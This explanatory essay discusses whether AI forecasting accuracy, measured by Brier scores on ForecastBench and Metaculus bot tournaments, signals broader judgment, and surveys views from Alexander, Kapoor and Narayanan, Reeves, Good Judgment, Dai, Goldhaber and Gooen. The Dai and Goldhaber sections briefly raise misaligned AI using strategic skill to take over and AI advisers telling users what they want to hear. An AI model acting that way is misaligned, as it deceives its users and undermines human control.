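# AI forecasting accuracy as a leading indicator of judgment

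## What forecasting accuracy measures and why it might reveal judgment

Forecasting accuracy is the degree to which the probabilities someone states agree with what later happens. Psychologists have measured it in people since the 1980s, and researchers now measure it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Until 2025 the models were clearly worse than the best human forecasters. In 2026 the difference became too small to detect in a spring tournament held by the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports the same change on a separate test.

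Interest in these scores comes largely from a worry that AI may increase what people can do before it improves how well they decide. If AI speeds up weapons design, or AI research itself, while the advice available to the people in charge does not improve, mistakes get bigger and there is less time to correct them. Forecasting accuracy is one of the few parts of good decision-making that researchers can measure, so it is a natural place to look for early signs of judgment in AI.

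### Scoring a probability

A single probability is hard to call right or wrong. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance and then sees it fail to happen did, after all, allow a 30% chance of that. The usual remedy comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the distance between the forecast and the outcome and averaging over many forecasts. For yes-or-no questions the common modern version is

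Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens, so a score near 0.25 is no achievement.

Brier's version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. The same 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, and the worst possible score is 2. Both versions are still in use, so equally accurate forecasts look twice as bad in the older human tournaments as in the newer AI tests.

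Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting a probability they did not believe. Squaring the error achieves this. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance should expect a forecast of 70% to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, a forecast of 100% has 0.30, and every other forecast is also worse than 70%.

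Scores identify the better forecaster only on average. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another, overconfident, says 90%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the accurate one gets 0.09, where lower is better. The overconfident forecaster therefore scores better on about seven in ten such questions. The accurate forecaster has the better average in the long run (0.21 against 0.25) because the overconfident one scores much worse when the event doesn't happen, but it takes around 84 such questions for that advantage to reach twice its standard error.

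In September 2011, forecasters in a human tournament had to estimate how likely it was that a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best of them started at roughly 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass, and the question resolved as a yes. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that teams trained in probability averaged 1.44 on that question, on a scale from 0 to 2 where higher scores are worse. Untrained people working alone averaged 1.31, so the trained teams did worse on this question even though their method was better.

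Calibration is one part of accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To check this, researchers group forecasts by stated probability and compare each probability with how often the events happened. Mellers and colleagues found that their forecasters were well calibrated overall but overconfident in their highest probabilities. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were correct only about 70% of the time.

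Good calibration isn't enough, though. In Brier's worked example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have had perfect calibration and would have been no help to anyone deciding when to carry an umbrella. The score for that would have been 0.42 on Brier's scale; the actual forecasts, which separated the wet occasions from the dry ones fairly well, scored 0.19. Statisticians call this second skill resolution, and the Brier score splits exactly into the two skills plus a term for how variable the events are:

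Brier score = calibration error − resolution + variability

The last term depends on the questions, not the forecaster, so raw scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

### Where the human yardstick comes from

Researchers now compare AI with human forecasters from a line of research that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) recounts the first stage, which Tetlock published in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. The experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. They also had little reason to try hard, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there was no public winner.

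In the second stage, which began in 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five university-based programs compete to produce the most accurate probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method of combining many people's forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and it beat the plain average of a control group's forecasts by 60%.

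The first superforecasters came from this tournament. After the first year, the Good Judgment Project put its 60 top performers, about 2% of the field, in five elite teams. If they had merely been lucky, their results should have slipped back towards the average in the second year, but they didn't. On forecasts made during a question's first week, their Brier scores averaged 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, compared with 0.38 to 0.40 for members of ordinary teams. Some of that advantage probably came from working with other very good forecasters, and Tetlock and colleagues still considered it an open question how well they would have done without the flattering label. The source of the advantage matters for the psychology, but less for anyone who only needs a high, stable human benchmark.

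Metaculus pays a group of Pro forecasters to serve as the human benchmark against bots, which are AI programs that forecast without human involvement. It selects Pros based on track records spanning several years. Each has forecast on at least 176 resolved questions, the median is over 900, and Metaculus estimates that all of them have ranked in its top 0.1%.

Two kinds of test put AI and these people on the same scale, and the tests have different weaknesses. One is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how it issues a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms, and software generates the rest from databases, such as whether a certain swimmer will still hold a world record next month. The regular rounds are good for following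 progress over years. But the superforecasters in the paper's comparison gave their answers in July 2024, and a model released in 2025 may not have answered any of the same questions. ForecastBench therefore uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which reduces the penalty for doing badly on hard questions and the credit for doing well on easy ones. This makes the comparison with people depend on how accurately difficulty is estimated.

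A tournament can compare bots with human forecasters directly. In early 2026, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. Ten human Pros answered 99 of the same questions, with their forecasts hidden so that no bot could copy them. Metaculus combined the Pros into one team and ten leading bots into another, then computed a head-to-head score based on how much more probability one team gave to the actual outcomes than the other did. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate. Because both teams faced the same questions, nobody has to estimate how hard the questions were. However, the sample is small, and there is a new result only once a season.

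### Judgment, and why forecasting stands in for it

Judgment, in the sense that matters for the worry about timing, means reaching sound conclusions and making sound choices under uncertainty, when no calculation or proof settles the answer. A minister needs it to decide whether to close schools in the first week of an epidemic, but a chess engine or a program that checks proofs doesn't need it.

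*Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, has the closest careful definition of judgment in the research literature, although the word it uses is wisdom. It defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning problems that can't be solved with analytic techniques such as optimization. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the process is changing underway, or because the situation is far outside past experience. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal tools, but these often conflict ("look before you leap", "he who hesitates is lost"). Wisdom therefore also requires what Johnson and colleagues call metacognitive skills: noticing what one doesn't know, looking for other points of view, and choosing which rule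 fits the case. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. They think AI has become smart much faster than it has become wise, and that it is weakest in these metacognitive skills.

Forecasting exercises many of the skills that make up judgment. No formula gives the probability of a coup, so the forecaster has to decide which past cases are comparable, how far to trust them, whose opinion to weigh, and when news justifies changing the estimate. Evidence from human forecasters is consistent with this. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reviewed four years of tournaments with more than 500 questions and found that the better forecasters had higher intelligence scores, knew more about politics, and were more willing to look for information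 that contradicted them. The strongest single behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often they updated their beliefs.

Forecasting tournaments leave out other parts of judgment. Everyone in a tournament wants a good score, so no one has to trade one value against another, and no one has to act on the forecast. Someone else has also already picked the question, which can be the hardest step. Gardner, in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds*, gives the example of asking on 1 September 2001 whether there would be a major terrorist attack in the United States within six months. Any honest answer would have been a very low probability, of little use to anyone, but asking the question at all would have shown a better grasp of the world than most people had. Johnson and colleagues make a related criticism of existing tests of metacognition, which mostly check whether a system's confidence is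 calibrated on narrow, well-defined tasks. Forecasting tournaments are much messier, so the criticism applies less to them, but they still don't test how a forecaster weighs conflicting values.

Forecasting is a useful yardstick mostly because the alternatives are hard to score. Assessing a strategy paper takes another person's judgment, and if the paper is vague, even the outcome may not show whether it was right. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, and that experts whose predictions fail tend to say that the event almost happened or is still coming. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff thought the Bay of Pigs invasion had roughly a 30% chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean something more likely. A number and a deadline remove this ambiguity, so the forecast can be scored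 against what happens.

Forecasting also avoids a problem peculiar to language models, which have read so much that a good exam result may show only that the answers were in the training data. Gardner, who wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, is unimpressed by a machine that wins at *Jeopardy!* for this reason. A model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that hasn't happened yet. And because thousands of people have already answered similar questions under the same rules, a model's score can be compared with theirs, which most measures of good sense don't allow.

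### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that changes before the thing one cares about, reliably enough to predict it. For example, building permits rise before house construction does, because builders need a permit before they can start building.

Building permits work as a leading indicator of housing construction for three reasons, and forecasting accuracy would need all three. First, officials can count permits reliably. Forecasting would need enough questions, and a fair enough comparison, for the score to reflect skill rather than luck. Second, more permits mean more houses. Similarly, a model's judgment on harder matters would need to tend to improve when its forecasting accuracy does. Evidence from people gives some support for this, but a machine could reach the same accuracy by a different route and may lack the habits of mind that go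 with good forecasting in people. Third, permits change before construction does. Forecasting accuracy would also need to change before judgment does, because an indicator that moves at the same time as its target gives no warning, even if it describes the present well.

Forecasting could come first in two senses. Models might become good at forecasting before they become good at other forms of judgment, such as advising a government or setting a research agenda. Or their forecasting might improve before their programming and mathematics do. Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose models match the best programmers in year one, the best forecasters in year two and the best policy advisers in year five. Someone watching forecasting scores would have three years' notice of good policy advice, but would have had no notice of the programming ability.

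## Four views of what AI forecasting progress shows

Whether better forecasting scores are an early sign of better judgment depends on what AI is getting better at when the scores rise, and on how much further they can rise. Writers on the subject disagree about both. Some treat forecasting as one of the best available signs of where AI is heading. Others expect the scores to stall, think the tests miss the part of forecasting that calls for judgment, or are concerned with a kind of judgment that no tournament tests.

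### Alexander and the trend line

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats forecasting as a sample of general intelligence. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), he points out that AI has far surpassed people only in a few limited domains, such as chess, Go and protein folding. He thinks forecasting matters more because this messy skill draws on "all of our higher faculties". An AI that forecast better than any person would have improved at several things at once, and it would be odd if none of those improvements helped with other hard decisions.

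Alexander's other premise is the trend in bots' scores. He reports that bots had been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, and that in July 2026 the best bots were level with the best people or slightly below. If the trend held, bots would be well ahead by the middle of 2027. Gardner had read a similar chart as showing that AI would match superforecasters around December 2026. That date turned out to be slightly late, since the Forecasting Research Institute announced probable parity in July. The fact that this extrapolation was nearly right is weaker evidence that the trend will continue past human level, because people had already shown that human-level accuracy was possible, and nobody has shown that much higher accuracy is.

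In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), Alexander gives a roughly 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters and a 30% chance that it will plateau at or slightly above their level. The gains he has in mind are modest. For events that happened after a prediction market priced them at 50%, the best possible AI might on average have given a probability of 54% to 62%. But he expects a system with that advantage to be better at other things too, such as designing policy or noticing the danger of a coronavirus-style pandemic before anyone thought to write a forecasting question about one.

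This last step would make accuracy an indicator of judgment, but Alexander asserts it with little argument. Gardner's terrorism question showed that noticing a danger and putting a probability on it are separate skills. They may well improve together in AI, but a forecasting score measures only the second.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting and works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, came round to a similar view. In 2025 he thought language models might be the wrong tool, because they didn't seem able to produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Then they solved important open problems in mathematics. By August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he had dropped the objection and thought that AI agents could reason through a forecasting question like a skilled person. If he was right to treat progress in mathematics as evidence about forecasting,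 mathematics was the leading indicator and forecasting came later. Forecasting might still be an early sign of forms of judgment that take AI even longer to develop.

Michael Dickens makes a more general case for expecting AI to develop judgment in *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026). He argues that the simplest extrapolation is that AI will soon learn to do things it now does badly. In 2021 AI could not reliably do arithmetic, and it wrote only short snippets of code that a person had to check. It has written code on its own only since 2025, and by August 2026 it was answering century-old conjectures every week. Someone who had extrapolated only from AI's strengths in 2021 would have missed most of this. Dickens says people often plan this way, expecting AI to write better code but never to do good strategic planning.

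Dickens is therefore wary of any project that would spend several years dividing work between AI and people according to what AI is good at today. In 2023 some people worked hard to learn how to phrase requests to get more out of language models. Within a couple of years the models understood ordinary requests well enough that the skill was worth little.

Dickens does not discuss forecasting tests, and he says he isn't predicting the order in which new skills will arrive. His argument therefore only partly addresses the worry about timing, which is a worry about order. Good strategic planning could be certain to arrive but still arrive too late to be useful. One of the strengths he lists is helping to build better AI, which would shorten the time available.

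Alexander also has doubts about whether accuracy on some kinds of questions extends to others. He notes that superforecasters and bots have been tested often on questions like who will win an election, but much less on long-term, society-wide or strange events. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. People he counts as part of his own movement were putting a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not give up hope for it. He decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, but admitted it looked bad to reject their advice the first time it challenged his worldview.

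By November, Alexander regarded AI's success on traditional forecasting questions as settled. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), he says it is still unclear how much accuracy falls on less traditional questions, such as what would happen if a certain party won, what a policy would cause, or how fast AI itself will improve. The forecasting researchers he spoke to expected AI to get better at "what if" questions gradually.

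In July 2026, Alexander thought that a year would give a good idea of whether AI was pulling well ahead of the best forecasters, and that two years should settle the question. If forecasting accuracy keeps improving, he expects AI to surpass people in other skills too, such as persuasion and research.

### Kapoor, Narayanan and Reeves on the limits of forecasting

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect progress in AI forecasting accuracy to level off. They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Its main thesis is that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

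Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction about forecasting on their account of human ability. People are slow, so machines easily beat them at tasks like chess that reward fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like that. They argue that in many other tasks, most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that even the best possible forecaster would make it because the events are partly random. If trained people are already close to that limit, machines can do only slightly better.

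For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and nothing anyone could learn in advance would change that. A perfect forecaster says 70% and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A person who says 65% has an expected score of 0.2125. The person's error adds 0.0025, and no forecaster can avoid the other 0.21.

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have some simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If both predictions hold, they argue, controlling AI becomes a much more tractable problem that can be addressed through auditing, monitoring and engineering safeguards. It would also matter less whether AI acquires good judgment in time, since people working with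 AI would still be as capable as any AI system they had to control.

The weak point is the claim that the remaining error is irreducible. In the calculation above, suppose half of those 70% events really had a 95% chance and the other half 45%. A forecaster who could tell them apart would have an expected score of about 0.15, so some of the supposedly irreducible error would be gone. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes this point with two examples. People predicting the structure of proteins had stalled at around 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached around 90%, and AI has proved theorems that people had spent years on. The limit in both cases was human ability, and it is hard to judge how random the world is when you understand less of it.

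Scores can't settle the matter either. On ForecastBench's index, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialized AI. Both are far below 100, but nobody knows how much of that gap a better forecaster could close.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and calls the forecasting prediction a baseless claim that is already being falsified, because language models have passed the median member of the public and were closing in on superforecasters. This misreads Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction, which is about trained people. The newest comparison with trained people still had Metaculus's team of Pros ahead by 0.26 points per question, a lead that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes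 as far too small to be statistically significant. The prediction is now facing its first real test, because bots have reached the level where Kapoor and Narayanan would expect them to stop improving and Alexander would expect them to continue.

That test would be easier to judge if "meaningfully" were defined by a number. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it isn't clear how much to allow for small, well-known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. If AI leads humans by a few points only because it is better calibrated, Alexander could reasonably call this progress past the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call it minor.

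Narayanan and Kapoor also have a reason to doubt that even a large lead would show much about judgment. They argue that the professional tasks that are easiest to score are usually the least like the work that matters. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which tests knowledge of law, but preparing a legal filing has no single right answer, and good lawyers disagree about strategy. They don't apply this argument to AI forecasting scores, but it would apply to some extent, because a forecasting question needs a deadline and a clear answer before anyone can score it, and many decisions have neither.

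Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, agrees with them about forecasting but little else. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (July 2026), he argues that most predictions people care about are roughly as hard as predicting next month's weather. For example, a game between two top teams is close to a coin flip. Knowing who plays at home helps a little, and reading the star players' Twitter feeds might add a tiny bit more. Some years ago, Reeves and his coauthors compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues, and found that the markets were only very slightly more accurate.

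So Reeves expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting, at least for the next couple of years, though he adds that this may not hold for a true superintelligence. Alexander replies that sport is a bad guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep games unpredictable, and nobody does this for geopolitics. He seems right. A forecaster can be very sure that the United States won't bomb Canada next month, and few professional league games are as predictable.

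The larger disagreement is about what a limit on forecasting would mean. Reeves thinks forecasting is a special case, and that Kapoor and Narayanan mistake it for the rule. He sees chess, mathematics and programming, where AI has overtaken or is overtaking the best people, as an early warning of what will happen almost everywhere. He compares Kapoor and Narayanan to someone who concludes that superintelligence is unlikely to be a big deal because AI is not on track to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

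If bots and the best human teams are still level in the summer of 2028, Kapoor and Narayanan will have been right about forecasting and could treat the result as support for their view of AI in general. Alexander says he would conclude that there may be something special about the human level, and that they would be right about persuasion and research too, at least in the near term. The result would not reassure Reeves, because he expects forecasting to plateau however dangerous AI becomes elsewhere.

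In an example with invented numbers, a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI will go far past people in most skills. If she shares Alexander's view, she might give a plateau in forecasting a 20% chance if AI does go far past people elsewhere and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Seeing the plateau should then lower her estimate from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%. If she shares Reeves's view, she would give a plateau a 90% chance in both cases, so seeing one should leave her estimate at 50%.

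A continued rise in AI forecasting accuracy would be easier to interpret. One of Kapoor and Narayanan's two examples would no longer support their view. Reeves tentatively accepts the other, persuasion, as a meaningful test of whether AI is a normal technology. Reeves would be wrong about forecasting but would have even more reason to worry about everything else.

### Good Judgment on sparse data

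Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's tournament team, sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. It has an interest in human forecasters remaining useful, but it also has long experience of what clients ask. It argues that AI is getting better at one kind of forecasting question while its clients mostly need another.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) separates questions where AI should do well from those where it may struggle by how much data is available. Interest rates, share prices and temperatures have long historical records, clear base rates and quick results, so AI should forecast them well. Clients more often ask about emerging risks or political situations with little precedent, where data are thin or conditions are changing fast. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch told the New York Times that machines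 are "backward looking by definition" in such conditions, and he expects people to keep a role there. If he is right, rising scores on tests with many questions about prices and temperatures reflect access to data more than judgment.

The phrase "by definition" is too strong. People also learn only from the past, and good forecasters start from historical base rates. Hatch needs evidence that people are better than machines at noticing when the past is no longer a guide.

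*Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, 2026) offers some evidence. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply towards the Federal Reserve not raising interest rates again. Superforecasters saw no signal from the Fed, barely changed their estimates, and were right. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters held at 100% for a cut, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system that the Financial Times later tested dipped below 90%. The system's written reasoning showed that it relied on market prices, and a forecaster that copies those prices can't correct for the market's overreactions.

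These cases illustrate the argument but do little to prove it. A market at 92% when the cut came would have a Brier score of 0.0064 on that question, and a superforecaster at 100% would have a score of 0. The difference is tiny, and an overconfident forecaster would also have scored 0. Interest-rate decisions are also among the most closely watched events in the world, with plenty of data available. They test whether a forecaster can disagree with a crowd, which is part of judgment, but they provide little evidence of how well someone forecasts when information is scarce.

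In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028. Experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of the superforecasters thought it wouldn't mean much. They objected to the age of the human answers and to the number of questions on weather, sport and finance. One thought closing the remaining gap would be "brutally hard" for AI because it takes restraint, excellent calibration and the ability to handle unusual types of question.

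Anyone who discounts a result in advance should accept that some other result would count against their view. In April 2026, Good Judgment emphasized the superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench's questions from prediction platforms, the category it called closest to its clients' needs. In July, a top-ranked AI system led on those questions, and Good Judgment objected that many of them were really about data series too. It had raised the same objection in April, but gave it less weight while the superforecasters were ahead.

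Good Judgment has described a test that it would accept. Public and private decision-makers would nominate the topics. People and AI systems would forecast over a range of time horizons, update their forecasts as news arrived, and post them on a public dashboard. If AI won, that would be strong evidence against the claim about sparse data.

Forecasters need well-written questions before they can start. In Good Judgment's trial runs, AI drafted questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous rules for settling the answer, and missed the political context that would make them useful. Dickens would point out that weaknesses like these tend not to last. Good Judgment expects AI to keep improving on short-term questions with plenty of data, and expects the best results to come from superforecasters and AI working together.

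Harford argues that people would still benefit from making forecasts even if AI became better at it everywhere. Working out a forecast forces experts and decision-makers to think through possible futures together, and people who take part in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarized. Someone who only reads an AI's forecast misses these benefits, much as a student who has a chatbot write an essay misses the thinking involved in writing it. AI forecasts could therefore become more accurate without improving the judgment of the people who use them.

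### Dai, Goldhaber and Gooen on strategy and philosophy

The remaining writers start from the decisions they think AI will have to help with. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, is concerned with recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one. Systems that were good enough at strategy might realize that this was too dangerous because they were not yet good enough at philosophy, strategy or alignment (getting AI to do what people intend). They could then advise a pause and help people arrange it. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai (2026) recommends that people work towards such systems if they are fairly confident that AI near the human level will be aligned, since better strategy would also make misaligned AI better at taking over.

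Dai had previously put more hope in making AI better at philosophy, so that it could help people get through the transition to advanced AI. He thinks that by default AI will be too weak at philosophical reasoning to do this well, and that fixing this may be too hard. Large-scale strategy has some of the same problems. There is little or no real-world feedback on whether a strategy was right, so training has to rely on human evaluations. But Dai thinks strategy may be significantly easier, because it is clearer what good strategy is and AI can build up to it from smaller strategic problems that are easier to train on.

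Dai's post does not mention forecasting accuracy, but its argument is a reason to be cautious about treating forecasting scores as evidence of judgment in strategy or philosophy, because those fields lack the feedback that forecasting questions supply. Still, a strategist has to predict what rivals will do if one side pauses, and a system that forecasts badly is unlikely to do that well. Poor forecasting would therefore be a fair reason to distrust an AI's strategic advice, though good advice would also require other abilities.

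Ben Goldhaber, who has written a series of posts about AI advisers, cares as much about whether people can trust the advice as about how clever it is. His central argument, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, depends on three conditions. People must turn to AI advisers they trust. The advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth and avoiding self-deception. They must also share enough of those methods for advisers and their users to trust one another's reasoning. He thinks such advisers would warn against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if it were dangerous, and that people could coordinate around the warning.

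Sharing matters because a government that gets good advice to slow down may still race ahead if it thinks its rivals are getting different advice. If every government knows that the others have access to equally good advisers, each can expect the rest to reach the same conclusion, and stopping becomes less risky. Goldhaber acknowledges that it might be too hard to check whether the advice is wise, and that building trustworthy advisers might take longer than building smarter ones.

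In a later post, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber (2026) says AI advisers would need to be well calibrated and honest. Calibration is the closest link between forecasting and his argument, because a tournament can check it. But he also worries that developers will train away an AI's concerns about AI development, or that the AI will tell users what they want to hear. A system could have either problem on the questions that matter most and still score very well on elections and oil prices. Goldhaber proposes "Epistemic Virtue Evals", which would test whether a system has the reasoning habits people would want in an adviser.

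Goldhaber and Dai differ on what will happen without special effort. In a comment beneath Dai's post, Goldhaber writes that he expects strategic competence largely to follow general capability, which is close to Alexander's view. But he thinks trusted, shared methods of reasoning won't appear by default, because they depend on auditing, validation and new institutions. Someone who agrees with Goldhaber could welcome rising forecasting scores as a sign of strategic skill and still think the hardest work hadn't started.

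Ozzie Gooen, who has spent years building software for estimating probabilities, is the most optimistic of these writers and says the most about forecasting. He argues that developers could use existing technology to build "AI intellectuals", systems that do the kind of strategic analysis people now expect from the best commentators. He disagrees with critics who say AI improves only at tasks where the answer is easy to check, arguing that it has also been getting better at the many aspects of programming that are hard to check. He finds AI's early forecasting results encouraging and thinks prediction markets would be a pretty good test of an AI intellectual, though only one among several.

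Gooen doesn't expect better accuracy alone to have much effect. Institutions already ignore good human forecasts, and he thinks many people would take time to notice if forecasts became 50% more accurate. He expects AI forecasting systems to improve gradually and to be useful well before they match the best people, while trust in them grows slowly.

Some evidence suggests that skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to AI, the subject these writers care about most. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions about AI with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitics, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. This evidence covers one subject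 in an unusual period, but an adviser would have to be right about that subject.

### The factual questions that divide them

| Question | Who expects yes | Who expects no, or doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon become far more accurate than the best people at geopolitical forecasting? | Alexander (about 70% likely) | Narayanan and Kapoor; Reeves, who allows a slight lead |
| If AI forecasting stays at the human level, will AI also stay near it in many other skills? | Narayanan and Kapoor; Alexander thinks it may | Reeves |
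| Will people keep an advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing? | Good Judgment | Dickens, who would not assume that any AI weakness will last |
| Will AI become good at strategy without special effort? | Goldhaber, for the most part | Dai, who wants people to work on it deliberately |

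## How AI forecasters drew level with the best people, 2023 to 2026

Everyone in that table bases their argument on the same short record. It begins in 2023, when OpenAI's best model could not reliably beat a person who answered 50% to every question. By the summer of 2026, a team of bots performed almost exactly as well as a team of paid human experts. Two long-running tests cover most of the years in between. ForecastBench shows fairly steady improvement, whereas the Metaculus tournaments show none for a year and then a jump.

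### Early studies against human crowds

Schoenegger and Park (2023, *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*) entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023. The tournament had 843 participants and covered big technology companies, US politics, disease outbreaks and the war in Ukraine. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median forecast of the human crowd, and not significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. Schoenegger and Park found no support in their data for the idea that GPT-4 was just keeping its forecasts close to 50%.

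*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built around GPT-4 that used news articles to make forecasts. The model wrote search queries, a program fetched articles, and the model rated them for relevance and summarized the best ones. Two versions of GPT-4 then each wrote out their reasoning and gave a probability several times, and the program averaged the results. One was the standard model, and the researchers had trained the other further on examples of reasoning that had led to better forecasts than the crowd's. All the test questions opened after June 2023, later than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

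The system had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Its improvement over constant 50% answers was about 70% as large as the crowd's. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone, so the system's forecasts contained a little information that the crowd had missed.

The third study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), combined forecasts from 12 language models so that individual errors would partly cancel, as they do in accurate human crowds. On 31 yes-or-no questions, the models' median forecast scored 0.20 and a crowd of 925 people scored 0.19. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few questions only a large difference would have been. The models also leaned markedly towards "yes", with an average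 forecast well above 50% although the outcomes split almost evenly.

In a second experiment, the same team showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own. The revisions improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. Averaging the models' original forecasts with the human ones improved accuracy even more, so the models weren't making the best use of the human median.

All three studies used a crowd as the human benchmark, and crowds are hard to beat. Metaculus says its Community Prediction, a median of all users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. But none of these studies compared AI with people chosen for their skill. ForecastBench and the Metaculus bot tournaments started making that comparison in the summer of 2024.

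### How ForecastBench works

Software generates half of the questions in each ForecastBench round by putting figures from public databases into templates. Bastani and colleagues call these dataset questions. The sources include FRED (a database of US economic statistics), Yahoo! Finance, Wikipedia, and ACLED, which counts armed clashes and protests around the world. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous year.

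The other half, called market questions, come from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. People wrote these for other people to forecast, so they are more varied. Examples include whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, and whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties in the summer of 2025.

The Baseline leaderboard is for plain models, without search, extra training or access to the market price. On the Tournament leaderboard, developers can add anything they like, and models receive the market price from about ten days before the deadline. Dataset questions come with the current value of whatever the question is about, such as the latest inflation expectation.

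ForecastBench updates its scores each night as questions resolve. A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because rankings based on fewer results are unreliable. Its final score is the equally weighted average of its scores on dataset questions and market questions.

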